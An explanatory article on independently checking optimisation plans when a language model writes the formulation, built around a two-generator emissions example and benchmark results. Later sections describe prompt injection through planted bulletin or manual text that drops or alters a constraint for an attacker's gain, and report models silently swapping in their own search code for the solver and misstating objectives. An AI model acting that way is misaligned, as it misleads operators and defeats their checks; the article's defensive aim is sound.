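# Checking an optimiser's plan against the operator's own constraints when a language model wrote the formulation

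## What does a solver's "optimal" status leave unchecked?

Mathematical optimisation finds the best plan among all the plans that obey a given set of rules. Grid companies use it to decide how much each power station should produce, and retailers use it to decide how much stock to order. Somebody first writes the decision down as mathematics, and a program called a solver then searches for the best plan. Writing the mathematics used to take a specialist, and Microsoft's *OptiMind*, which introduces a small language model for the job, puts the time for a complex problem at between a day and several weeks. Large language models can now write the mathematics from a plain description. The solver then returns a plan with a status, ideally "optimal".

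A solver's "optimal" status applies only to the formulation the solver received. If the language model left out one of the rules, the solver finds the best plan under the remaining rules and still reports "optimal". One remedy is an independent checker, a program that tests the plan against the rules as the operator wrote them and uses no rules or data from the language model's output.

### From a description to a plan

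The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the decision and its limits. The operator describes the problem in words and supplies data such as prices, capacities and forecasts. A language model uses these to write the formulation, which is the mathematics the solver receives, usually as program code. The solver returns a candidate plan, and somebody acts on it. Writing the formulation is still the hard part of this process. Brucato, Kholodkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decisionhouse* that established tools already exist for extracting the data, running the solver and reading back its results.

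The person who acts on the plan may be unable to read the formulation. Sharma (2026), in *Could AI-Enabled Math Tools Help People Escape in…*, describes a platform under development at the University of Maryland that would let someone fleeing a flood or wildfire describe their surroundings to a phone and get an evacuation route. They would not need to understand the mathematics and would have little time to check it.

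A formulation consists of decision variables, constraints and an objective. Decision variables are the numbers the solver may choose, such as the output of a generator. Constraints are the rules that limit the choice. The objective is the quantity to make as small or as large as possible, often cost or profit. AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *OptiMUS-0.3*, an early system that goes from text to solver, write the general form roughly like this:

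minimise c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ
subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ (≤, = or ≥) bᵢ, for each row i = 1, …, m
and lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each variable, where some of the xⱼ must be whole numbers.

The x's are the decision variables and the c's are their unit costs. Each row i is one constraint, with coefficients a and limit b, and l and u are the lowest and highest values a variable may take. The problem is a linear program if no variable has to be a whole number, and a mixed-integer program if some do, because they count trucks or record whether a machine is on. The feasible region is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint, and a constraint is binding at a plan if the plan leaves no slack in it.

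Written this way, a formulation is little more than a table of numbers. A row can be missing (an omitted constraint), contain a wrong number, direction, index or unit (an altered constraint), or impose a limit the operator never asked for (a spurious constraint).

### Two generating units and an emissions cap

Suppose an operator runs two generating units. Unit A produces a megawatts at a cost of 20 per megawatt, and unit B produces b megawatts at 50. The operator wants the lowest total cost, 20a + 50b, under these rules:

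- a + b ≥ 100 (the units must meet demand)
- a ≤ 90 and b ≤ 80 (the rating of each unit)
- 0.9a + 0.4b ≤ 75 (the emissions cap)
- a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

These rules are the invariant set, the operator-defined constraints that every plan must satisfy. They are stored where the language model cannot access them.

Every surplus megawatt costs money, so the best plan produces exactly 100. Unit A is cheaper, so it should produce as much as the rules allow. With b = 100 − a, emissions are 40 + 0.5a, so the cap of 75 limits unit A to 70. The optimum is a = 70, b = 30, at a cost of 2,900. Demand and the emissions cap are binding, while the two ratings have 20 and 50 megawatts of slack.

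Suppose the language model omits the emissions cap but writes everything else correctly. Without the cap, unit A runs at its full rating, so the solver returns a = 90, b = 10 at a cost of 2,300 and reports the plan as optimal. Emissions are 0.9 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 85, which exceeds the cap of 75.

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, the reference page of a widely used commercial solver, defines OPTIMAL as "Model was solved to optimality (subject to tolerances)". The "model" here is the formulation, and a tolerance is the amount by which a solution can violate a constraint and still be accepted. Gurobi has no other description of the problem to check the formulation against, so it can correctly report OPTIMAL even when the formulation doesn't match the operator's constraints.

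This error looks like good news to the operator, who sees a saving of 600. Removing a constraint can only enlarge the feasible region, so in a minimisation the reported cost either stays the same or falls. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for code that runs without error and returns a plan the solver accepts, although the formulation is wrong. Its examples are an inventory model that omits shelf life, so its plan uses expired stock, and a routing model without delivery windows, which sends trucks to customers who have already left.

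The usual debugging won't help much either. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) notes that existing systems call their debugging module only when the solver code raises an execution error, and the code without the emissions cap raises none. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) feed the output of each run back to the model so it can revise its work. This raised accuracy for most of the models they tried, but their best average over nine benchmarks was still about 73 per cent. Revision has limits because a cost of 2,300 and a status of "optimal" show no sign of an error.

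Some omissions are easy to notice. Without the demand constraint, the cheapest plan is to switch both units off at zero cost, which any operator would notice. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention another sign, which is that the solver reports the problem as "unbounded". This means the objective can improve forever, perhaps because a constraint is missing. Omitting the emissions cap is worse because the resulting plan is plausible. Both units run, they meet demand exactly, and each stays within its rating.

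Wrong variable types can do similar damage. If the two units could run only in steps of 25 megawatts, the problem would be a mixed-integer program, but if the language model overlooked the steps, the solver would still return a = 70, b = 30. Rounding each figure to the nearest step gives 75 and 25, which meets demand but puts emissions at 77.5. The best plan that respects the steps is a = 50, b = 50, at 3,500. In an introduction to discrete optimisation, Serra (2025) warns against this kind of rounding in general. Lian and colleagues describe a common failure in which language models use continuous variables for things that come only in whole units.

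A careful reader would spot all of this in a problem with two variables, but real dispatch problems are larger. In *ProOPF*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of plain-language requests for power-system models. They note that even a small test network with nine connection points typically has more than 20 variables and 60 constraints. Some requests give explicit numbers, such as a 10 per cent rise in load at one point. Others mention only a heatwave and the risk of sagging lines, and the language model has to infer that the limits on those lines go down. The operator then gets back a formulation in which the language model has decided which limits changed. Leading models scored below 30 per cent on the benchmark.

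### Three questions behind one status

An operator who reads "optimal" and acts on the plan has assumed a yes to three different questions:

- Does the plan satisfy the invariants?
- Does the formulation express what the operator meant?
- Did the solver solve the formulation correctly?

To test the plan against the invariants, the checker substitutes a and b into each rule and compares the two sides. This arithmetic requires neither the formulation nor the solver.

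A formulation can fail to express what the operator meant for more than one reason. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translating the description into mathematics from translating the mathematics into code. A language model can write the emissions cap correctly in its equations and then leave it out of the program. The operator's description may also be incomplete before either step. If it never mentioned emissions, a faithful translation still produces a = 90, b = 10, so agreement with the description is not quite the right test.

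The solver's work is the least likely of the three to fail, but solvers are large programs with bugs. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a major open-source solver, counts 51 bugs related to mixed-integer programming in the change log for releases 8.0.1 to 8.1.1. Some solvers can supply a certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the solver's claim without repeating the search, but the certificate also covers only the formulation that the solver received.

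The two units are enough to show how much the answers can differ. The solver works correctly in every row of the table except the last two, where it wrongly reports "optimal".

| What went wrong | Plan returned | Cost | Plan satisfies the invariants? | Formulation as meant? | Solved correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a = 70, b = 30 | 2,900 | yes | yes | yes |
| Emissions cap omitted | a = 90, b = 10 | 2,300 | no | no | yes |
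| Rating of unit B omitted | a = 70, b = 30 | 2,900 | yes | no | yes |
| Spurious rule b ≥ 40 | a = 60, b = 40 | 3,200 | yes | no | yes |
| Solver stops too early | a = 60, b = 40 | 3,200 | yes | yes | no |
| Solver overshoots the cap | a = 72, b = 28 | 2,840 | no | yes | no |

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to any other. The only implication among them is that if the formulation is right, including its data, and the solver solved it correctly, then the plan satisfies the invariants to within the tolerance. A plan can also satisfy the invariants when the formulation is wrong. For example, the formulation that omits unit B's 80-megawatt rating still produces the right plan today, because b is only 30. But if a fault limited unit A to 10 megawatts, the two units together could produce at most 90, no plan would meet demand, and the correct status would be "infeasible".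 With the faulty formulation, the solver would return a = 10, b = 90 and the status "optimal", even though b exceeds unit B's rating.

Li and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, which mostly grade a formulation by whether it reaches the known optimal value. A formulation can reach that value on one instance while lacking a constraint that doesn't bind there. Even leaving out a constraint that does bind can leave the result unchanged. ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) announces a service that lets an assistant write a formulation and have a solver solve it, and says that OPTIMAL means "a proven optimum". Its example is a workshop that has 400 machine hours and can sell at most 100 chairs and 40 tables. A chair takes 2 hours and brings a profit of 45, and a table takes 5 hours and brings 80. The service returns 100 chairs and 40 tables for a profit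 of 7,700, which uses exactly 400 hours. Without the machine-hours constraint, the sales limits alone lead to the same plan, profit and status. The result is a proven optimum, but it gives the workshop's owner no evidence that the assistant included the machine-hours constraint.

### Which parts to trust

A check against the invariants is useful only if the language model has no influence over it. The trusted parts of the pipeline are therefore the operator's constraint definitions and data, and the checker. Everything the language model wrote is untrusted, including the formulation, the code, the accompanying explanation and any figure it copied from one place to another.

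Calling a part "trusted" means that the check cannot detect an error in it, not that the part is correct. If an operator types 85 for the emissions cap instead of 75, the checker will pass the plan a = 90, b = 10.

An "optimal" status leaves the data unchecked as well as the rules. Lian and colleagues saw language models make up data values instead of repairing faulty code, and had to add a check that blocks code from overwriting the data. Suppose the model writes the emissions cap with a coefficient of 0.7 for unit A, where the operator has 0.9. The solver again returns a = 90, b = 10. A checker that took its coefficients from the model's file would compute emissions of 67 and approve the plan. With the operator's coefficient, it would compute 85 and reject the plan.

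An operator may have good reason to rely on the solver, but the solver works on untrusted input. In many systems the language model also writes the code that calls the solver and prints the status, so the word "optimal" can reach the operator through untrusted code. The simplest approach is to treat the plan and the status as untrusted too. This adds almost no work, since the checker needs only the values of a and b and computes the rest.

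*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, but its language model learns to imitate a solver's switching decisions and proposes the actions directly. The paper treats these proposals as candidate plans that existing grid-analysis tools can verify before anyone carries them out.

None of this depends on why the formulation is wrong. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), language-model agents ran planning studies on a power grid, and in one study they ranked cost above feasibility "simply because cost was listed before feasibility in the prompt". No attacker was involved there, but one could cause a similar error on purpose through prompt injection. As *SecInfer* (2025) describes it, the attacker hides an instruction in data from an untrusted source,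 and the language model carries out the attacker's task instead of the intended one. For example, a fuel supplier's bulletin among the operator's documents might contain a line saying that the emissions cap does not apply this week. Whether the model dropped the cap because of that line or made an ordinary error, the checker, which does not read the bulletin, receives a = 90, b = 10, computes 85 and rejects the plan.

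An attacker, unlike someone who makes a mistake, can choose an error that the check will not catch. The owner of unit B would gain little from a plan that breaks the emissions cap, but would gain more from an injected instruction to add the rule b ≥ 40. The plan becomes a = 60, b = 40, and every invariant holds, but the operator pays 300 more than necessary and unit B, at 50 per megawatt, takes in an extra 500. By the check's own standard, this plan should pass, and it does, because the operator never defined a limit on cost.

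## How do constraints get lost or changed when a language model writes the formulation?

A language model can get a constraint wrong when it reads the description, writes the rule as mathematics, copies in the operator's numbers, or turns the result into solver code. In 2024 AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues sorted the failures of their OptiMUS system into three groups: missing or wrong constraints, an unsuitable mathematical model, and faulty code. Li and colleagues now list 83 types of error, of which 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code.

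Some errors outside the 31 constraint types, listed under the objective, the variables or the code, also let the solver break one of the operator's limits.

### Reading the description

A description usually mixes firm limits with preferences, and the language model has to tell them apart. One of the objective errors on the list is "softening a hard constraint", which moves a rule from the constraints into the objective, where breaking it only adds a penalty. Suppose the language model replaces the emissions cap of 75 with a charge of 40 for each unit of emissions above 75. Once emissions reach 75, replacing a megawatt from unit B with one from unit A saves 30 but adds 0.5 units of emissions, for a penalty of 20. The solver therefore runs unit A at its full rating and returns a = 90, b = 10, for a total of 2,700 including penalties. Any charge below 60 leads to the same plan. Searching the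 formulation for the cap could miss this error, because the number 75 and the right coefficients still appear in it.

A constraint can also change when the language model misreads a quantifier. Li and colleagues give the example of flights that each need exactly one captain. If the formulation requires at least one, the solver may assign two.

Other rules never appear in the description because everyone in the trade knows them. A crew schedule can cover every flight and still leave a crew at the wrong airport because nobody wrote down that crews must return to their base. A checker catches this only if the operator has added that rule to the invariant set.

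### Writing the mathematics

Even if the language model understands the rule, it can write the wrong expression. The table shows what happens to the two-unit plan when a different expression replaces 0.9a + 0.4b ≤ 75.

| In place of the emissions cap | Plan returned | Cost | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a = 90, b = 10 | 2,300 | 85 |
| Flipped inequality: 0.9a + 0.4b ≥ 75 | a = 90, b = 10 | 2,300 | 85 |
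| Swapped coefficients: 0.4a + 0.9b ≤ 75 | a = 90, b = 10 | 2,300 | 85 |
| A separate cap for each unit: 0.9a ≤ 75 and 0.4b ≤ 75 | a = 83.3, b = 16.7 | 2,500 | 81.7 |

Omitting the constraint, flipping its inequality and swapping two coefficients all produce the same plan here. By checking the plan, the operator can therefore find that it breaks the emissions cap, but not which error caused this, so whoever repairs the formulation still has to inspect it.

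Larger formulations usually state constraints in families, using an index such as "for every flight f" or "for every hour t", and the index can also be wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, a variable with the subscripts c and f records whether crew c serves flight f, but a later constraint reverses the subscripts. If there are as many crews as flights, the code may run without an error even though the constraint applies to the wrong pairs.

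Rules of the form "if this, then that" are also easy to reverse. Suppose unit B may produce only when it is switched on. The usual constraint is b ≤ 80y, where y is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Writing b ≤ 80(1 − y) instead lets the unit produce only when it is off. If switching on costs money, the solver can set y to 0, schedule unit B at 30 megawatts and avoid the charge.

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, scored the individual parts of each formulation as well as the final answer. They gave four benchmark problems to GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math, using six styles of prompt. They measured constraint recall, which is the share of the correct constraints that the formulation contains, and constraint precision, which is the share of the formulation's constraints that are correct. They also measured numerical error by comparing the generated and correct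 constraints at the same values of the variables.

Solver performance depended mainly on high recall and low numerical error, and less on precision. This is plausible because an extra constraint is often harmless, while a missing one lets the solver choose plans that should be ruled out. But four problems are little evidence for a general rule, and extra constraints can do harm. The spurious rule b ≥ 40, for example, costs the operator of the two units 300.

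Their most useful result for an operator comes from an aircraft assignment problem. The language model found the availability and demand constraints, missed the capacity constraint and the one that makes the variables binary, and added a non-negativity constraint that didn't belong. Its recall was 2 out of 4 and its precision 2 out of 3. The solution still had an optimality gap of zero, meaning its objective value was exactly right.

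Recall also doesn't measure whether an omission affects the plan. Omitting unit B's rating lowers recall as much as omitting the emissions cap, although only the missing cap makes today's plan wrong.

### Copying the numbers

Now suppose the language model writes every rule correctly but copies the emissions cap as 80 instead of 75. The lowest-cost plan still produces exactly 100 megawatts, so emissions are 40 + 0.5a and the wrong cap limits unit A to 80 megawatts. The solver returns a = 80, b = 20 at a cost of 2,600. Emissions are 0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 80, which is 5 above the real cap.

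This altered constraint is harder to spot than a missing one. A reader of the formulation would see an emissions cap in the right place, with the right coefficients and a believable limit. The solver's output wouldn't reveal the error either, because the constraint is binding at the returned plan, as it should be.

The damage depends on which wrong number the language model writes:

| Cap in the formulation | Plan returned | Cost | Within the real cap of 75? |
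|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | none (infeasible) | – | – |
| 70 | a = 60, b = 40 | 3,200 | yes |
| 75 (correct) | a = 70, b = 30 | 2,900 | yes |
| 80 | a = 80, b = 20 | 2,600 | no |
| 85 or more | a = 90, b = 10 | 2,300 | no |

A misplaced decimal point is obvious if it makes the cap of 75 too low, but invisible if it makes the cap too high. With a cap of 7.5, no plan can meet demand, because even the cleanest mix of the two units emits 50. With a cap of 750, the constraint never binds. A cap of 70 wastes 300, but the plan still passes a check against every invariant.

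Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* that the main weakness of capable language models has become "binding", which means putting each number in its place. They distinguish this from modelling, which means choosing the right structure. They tested nine language models on resource-allocation problems that had 2 to 20 variables and gave every number in ordinary prose. GPT-5 solved 87.9 per cent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89.9 per cent. For each of the nine models, between 60.4 and 92.3 per cent of failures had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimal value.

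They count all of these as binding errors, which is probably a slight overcount. Some may be mathematical errors instead, since a flipped inequality also leaves the number of constraints unchanged. Their worked example, however, is a fairly clear binding error. GPT-5 had to write a problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints. It got the objective, all the bounds and 12 of the constraints right. The remaining constraint, on late deliveries, contained an extra term of 3.16 times one variable, which belonged to a constraint on safety risk. The error changed the optimal value from 581.41 to 580.06, or about 0.2 per cent.

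All of Opus 4.6's binding errors, and 87 per cent of GPT-5's, changed the optimal value by less than 5 per cent. An operator can't expect to notice a change that small in the cost, but the plan can still break a limit. For example, if the language model copied the two-unit cap as 76, the cost would be 2,840, only 2 per cent below the correct figure, and the plan would exceed the cap.

Language models make more mistakes putting data into a formulation when there is more of it, even if the mathematics stays the same. On transportation problems, where a company ships goods from suppliers to customers, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano both solved every small instance. On large instances, which averaged about 23,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 solved 90 per cent and GPT-5-Nano 32 per cent. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to compounding errors. If a language model copies each number correctly 99.9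 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all of 1,000 numbers right only about 37 per cent of the time. Newer models will score differently, but errors will still compound as long as the models copy numbers one by one.

Asking the model to take more care doesn't seem to help. Explicit warnings in the prompt lowered GPT-5-Nano's score on the resource-allocation problems from 49.2 to 45.7 per cent, and adding a worked example lowered it to 44.4 per cent.

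Language models are much more accurate when they don't have to copy the numbers themselves. Gao and colleagues put the numbers in a data file and had the model write code to load them. On 150 problems from three categories, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 83.3 to 100 per cent and GPT-5-Nano's from 38 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed when they padded the prompts with irrelevant text to restore their original length, so the gain came from the data file and not from a shorter prompt.

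But the data file has to be correct. In a test on 100 problems, GPT-5-Nano solved 47 per cent when it wrote everything in one go, 78 per cent when it was given a correct data file, and 31 per cent when it first had to build the file from the description. It renamed some fields, left others out, and read "90% confidence" as 90 instead of 0.9. Leaving out a field, such as the number of missed deliveries the operator allows, can remove a whole constraint.

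Most operators already have their prices, ratings and limits in a database, so they can supply a correct file. The formulation should load the emissions cap from that file. The language model can still load the wrong field, but it can't miscopy 75 as 80.

### Writing the solver code

Li and colleagues use the term "omitted constraint materialization" for cases where a constraint appears in the equations but not in the code. Anyone who reviews only the equations will miss the omission.

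Code can also add only part of a family of constraints. Suppose the two units run for 24 hours with the same demand and the same emissions cap in each hour. The mathematical formulation applies the cap to every hour, but the code adds it after the loop over the hours instead of inside it, so only the last hour is capped. The solver returns a = 90, b = 10 for the first 23 hours and a = 70, b = 30 for the last one. The total cost is 55,800 instead of 69,600, and checking only the last hour would not reveal the error.

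Hard-coded numbers cause the same problem later. If the code contains the figure 75 instead of loading the cap from the operator's data, it works until the operator changes the cap. If the cap drops to 70 next month, the code still returns a = 70, b = 30, with emissions of 75.

Language models also add constraints nobody asked for, especially when prompted for speed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three language models write solving programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, with 4,577 instances in all. One version of the prompt asked only for a correct program, and another also asked for an efficient one. The second prompt produced median speed-ups of only 3 to 12 per cent, and some of the resulting programs contained bounds that the language model had made up to narrow the search and never verified. Such a bound is a spurious constraint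 if it excludes valid plans.

The efficiency prompt mainly hurt the results of DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the three models. With the OR-Tools solver called from Python, 83.9 per cent of the solutions its programs returned were correct under the plain prompt, compared with 67.8 per cent under the efficiency prompt. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than a percentage point. Even the best combination of language model, prompt and modelling language returned wrong solutions 7.5 per cent of the time. Not all of these broke a constraint, because the verifier also rejected valid but suboptimal plans for optimisation problems.

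The language models tested by Wang and colleagues also kept adding their own time limits, which would have stopped the solver early, and wrapped the solver call in code that silently switched to search code they had written themselves on hard instances. Wang and colleagues had to forbid both to make a fair comparison. An operator whose pipeline allows that switch may receive a plan that no solver produced. Constraints can also disappear later, if a pipeline deletes them to repair a formulation that has no solution.

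### Auditing the formulation with more language models

One way to catch errors in the formulation is to have other language models read it. Li and colleagues built OptArgus to do this. It looks for places where the description, the mathematics and the code disagree.

In OptArgus, a coordinating agent first extracts the requirements from the description and separates the firm ones from the preferences. It then decides which of four specialists to call. They cover the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. Each specialist reports suspected errors with a type from the list of 83, the supporting evidence and a score for its strength. The code specialist also uses programmed checks, such as one for syntax errors. All agents share a record, so the coordinator can ask a second specialist to look at a finding that depends on its area. For example, an objective may look wrong because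 a variable is badly defined. Finally, a judging agent and a set of fixed rules remove duplicates and rank the remaining findings. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports no error.

The comparison was a single language model that received the same material and the same list of error types. Both systems ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct formulations: share with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
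| 1,266 formulations with one planted error: top finding has the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Same formulations: top finding is in the right family | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| 6,292 formulations by 13 language models: F1 for any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Same formulations: F1 for constraint errors | 0.504 | 0.579 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. OptArgus does better than the single agent on every row, and it raises far fewer false alarms, which makes it much more usable. Some of this advantage depends on the underlying language model. When Qwen3-Max-Preview replaced DeepSeek-V3.2, the two systems named the exact type of a planted error almost equally often, at 36.9 and 36.8 per cent.

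OptArgus has an F1 of 0.579 for constraint errors, which is still too low for an operator to rely on, and it raises a false alarm on about one correct formulation in seven. It is therefore better suited to helping a person find errors than to deciding whether a plan is safe to use. Because it checks the formulation against the description rather than the invariant set, it may also miss a rule that the description leaves out.

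Experts labelled all 6,292 formulations by hand. They found constraint errors in 571 (9 per cent), variable errors in 1,126 (18 per cent) and objective errors in only 92.

The experts also checked formulations that had reached the correct optimal value. Across all thirteen language models, 580 of 4,788 such formulations, or about 12 per cent, contained an error of some kind, not necessarily in the constraints. The lowest rate was 1.0 per cent, for MiniMax-M2.5. The rate was 31.1 per cent (110 of 354) for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model that its developers had trained specially for optimisation. The thirteen did not include stronger systems such as GPT-5.4, because they would have made too few mistakes on these fairly easy problems to be worth labelling.

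Gao and colleagues reached a different result. They compared the formulations behind correct answers to their resource-allocation problems with the reference versions, and found no genuinely different formulation that had reached the right value by luck. They credit their randomly generated coefficients, which make a coincidence very unlikely. That argument works for constraints that bind at the optimum, but a constraint with slack, such as unit B's rating, can still be lost without changing the optimal value. The different problem sets probably explain much of the disagreement, and an operator's real data may well look more like the textbook problems in the OptArgus study, with round numbers and plenty of slack.

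### Text planted in the documents

An attacker can also cause any of these errors deliberately through prompt injection, as with the false line in the fuel supplier's bulletin. The planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. A bulletin that gives the emissions cap as 80 produces the altered-cap case above, with a = 80, b = 20 and emissions of 80. A sentence that calls the cap "a target for the year" could lead the language model to turn it into a penalty. A sample program in a manual could contain an extra bound for the language model to copy. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would pass all three, because legitimate documents contain similar text, such as bulletins announcing that an operator has changed its limits.

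The language model cannot reliably tell a real amendment from a forged one by reading it. An auditing system that reads the same documents has the same problem, so it may report that the formulation agrees with them perfectly even when one of them is forged.

The error rates in this section don't measure how often such an attack would work, since they come from tests without an attacker. An attacker could reword the text until the attack works. Loading the numbers from the operator's file blocks the simplest version, because a false cap in a bulletin then can't replace the real one. But planted text could still cause the language model to leave the constraint out.

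## How is a plan re-evaluated against the original constraints?

An operator can find out whether a plan breaks an invariant without knowing which error, if any, the formulation contains. The independent checker follows the same steps for every plan.

### The procedure

The checker receives the solver's output and holds its own copy of the invariants and the operator's data. It works as follows:

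1. Take only the values of the decision variables from the output. Ignore the status, the reported cost and any list of satisfied constraints.
2. Translate the values into the operator's quantities, such as "output of unit A in megawatts", using a mapping that the operator fixed in advance.
3. Confirm that each quantity appears exactly once and is a finite number, and that no entry refers to a unit, site or hour that doesn't exist.
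4. Check the domains. Where the operator requires a whole number, the value must lie within the tolerance of one, and the checker then rounds it.
5. Compute the violation of every invariant, using the operator's coefficients and limits.
6. Recompute the objective from the operator's prices and compare it with the reported figure.
7. Reject the plan if any value is missing or invalid, or if any violation exceeds its tolerance. Otherwise accept it.
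8. Record the plan, the violations, the tolerances, the verdict, and the versions of the invariants and data.

For a rule of the form "left side ≤ limit", the violation is max(0, left side − limit). For "≥" it is max(0, limit − left side), and for an equality it is the absolute difference between the two sides. The plan a = 90, b = 10, which the solver returns when the emissions cap is missing, gives these results:

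| Invariant | Left side | Limit | Violation | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≥ 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | yes |
| a ≤ 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | yes |
| b ≤ 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 | yes |
| 0.9a + 0.4b ≤ 75 | 85 | 75 | 10 | no |
| a ≥ 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| b ≥ 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The checker rejects the plan because emissions are 10 above the cap. It also computes a cost of 20 × 90 + 50 × 10 = 2,300, which matches the solver's figure. This match doesn't show that the plan meets the constraints, since the formulation had the right prices and only lacked the cap. The checker should evaluate all the invariants even after finding a violation, because whoever repairs the formulation will want the full list of violations.

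A missing value can cause a checker to wrongly accept a plan. Many programs represent a missing value as "not a number", and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A checker with the rule "reject if emissions > 75" would therefore accept a plan whose emissions it couldn't compute. The safer rule is "accept only if emissions ≤ 75". The checker also shouldn't replace a missing value with zero. If b went missing from the plan a = 80, b = 20, emissions would appear to be 72 instead of 80.

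Some systems ask a language model to do this check. One prompt in *Opt-Verifier* gives the language model the solution and the problem description, and tells it to answer "Yes" if the solution is optimal and meets the constraints. But the language model may get the arithmetic wrong, and the description may omit a constraint that matters. Gurobi's *Testing*, a page of advice on optimisation models written by a language model, suggests asking the language model for code that checks whether the solution is feasible. Running code is better than relying on the language model's opinion, but if the language model writes the code from a formulation that omits a constraint, such as an emissions cap, the check will omit it too.

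### Why checking costs so little

The checker evaluates one plan, while the solver has to show that no better plan satisfies the constraints. For linear constraints, the checker needs about one multiplication per coefficient. A million constraints with ten variables each take about ten million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or less. The solver may face far more possibilities, since just 30 on/off switches allow more than a billion combinations. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but many such problems are NP-hard. As Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) note in *DCP-Bench-Open*, solving time can then grow exponentially with problem size in the worst case.

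The practice of checking a solver's answer predates language models. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) describes the minimum check as confirming that the solution is feasible and has the claimed objective value. The independent checker does the same arithmetic with the operator's constraints instead of the solver's.

### A benchmark that checks every constraint

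Language models do badly when they have to produce the plan themselves. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 200 fully specified problems in ten areas, including crew assignment, vehicle routing and production planning. The models had one attempt to return a complete plan, without using a solver or writing a formulation. A program then checked the plan against every constraint.

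Each area has a schema that fixes the form of the answer, a program that builds the problem for Gurobi, and a separate verifier. A language-model agent created each problem by turning a short brief, such as a mid-size electronics retailer at peak season, into a concrete scenario with numbers. If Gurobi found that no plan could satisfy the scenario, it returned a small set of conflicting constraints and the agent tried again. Tso and colleagues kept only problems for which Gurobi had proved a plan optimal, so every problem has a valid plan.

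The verifier first parses the answer and checks for unknown identifiers, negative quantities and missing fields. It then evaluates every constraint, whether common to the area or specific to the scenario, and produces a readable message for each violation. Next, it recomputes the objective from the decisions, ignoring the figure the language model reported, and compares the result with Gurobi's optimum. A plan with any violation counts as infeasible, as does an answer the verifier can't parse.

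An operator can copy everything except the comparison with the optimum, which requires a formulation that is already known to be right.

| Language model | Feasible plans | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum | Wrong self-reported objective (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 26 |
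| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% | 34 |

These rates are weak evidence of how often a solver's plan would break an invariant, because a solver enforces whatever constraints it receives. Tso and colleagues consider a formulation plus a solver more reliable for most uses. The sample is also small, with one attempt at each of 20 problems per area, and newer language models may do better.

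The last column is more useful to an operator because it shows why the checker has to recompute the objective. In 150 of the 1,200 answers, the reported objective didn't match the decisions. GPT-5.2-pro once returned a correct assignment with an objective 2.3 times the true value. Gemini 3 Pro Preview sometimes confused percentages with decimals and reported a return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057.

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still be a poor one. In facility location, where a company decides which warehouses to open, 85 per cent of the plans were feasible, but none came within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. The median feasible plan was 9.4 per cent worse than the optimum.

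Feasibility varied greatly between areas and was as low as 0.8 per cent in crew assignment. Of the 4,314 violations, 691 came from bin packing, mostly because the language models assigned items to bins that didn't exist. Another 1,412 came from project planning, where most of the messages were about a task's duration being too short. Tso and colleagues conclude that the language models misunderstood how durations work.

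The same message could also appear if the plan and the verifier count periods differently. A task that takes three periods and starts in period 4 finishes in period 6 if "finish" means the last period it occupies, or in period 7 if it means the first free period afterwards. A verifier that uses the second definition but receives 6 will compute a duration of two periods and report a violation, although the schedule is fine. An operator's checker can make this mistake whether or not it occurred in the benchmark.

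### Matching the values to the operator's quantities

The checker can calculate correctly but use the wrong values if the mapping assigns variables to the wrong units. Take the plan a = 80, b = 20, which resulted from miscopying the emissions cap as 80. Suppose x₁ is unit B's output and x₂ is unit A's in the formulation, but the mapping swaps them. The checker then evaluates a = 20, b = 80. This plan meets demand, stays within both ratings and emits only 50, which is under the cap, so it passes. If the operator then runs the units as the formulation specifies, they emit 80.

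Recomputing the cost reveals the swap, because the solver reported 2,600 but the checker gets 20 × 20 + 50 × 80 = 4,400. The operator should find the cause of a mismatch like this before using the plan, even though it breaks no invariant.

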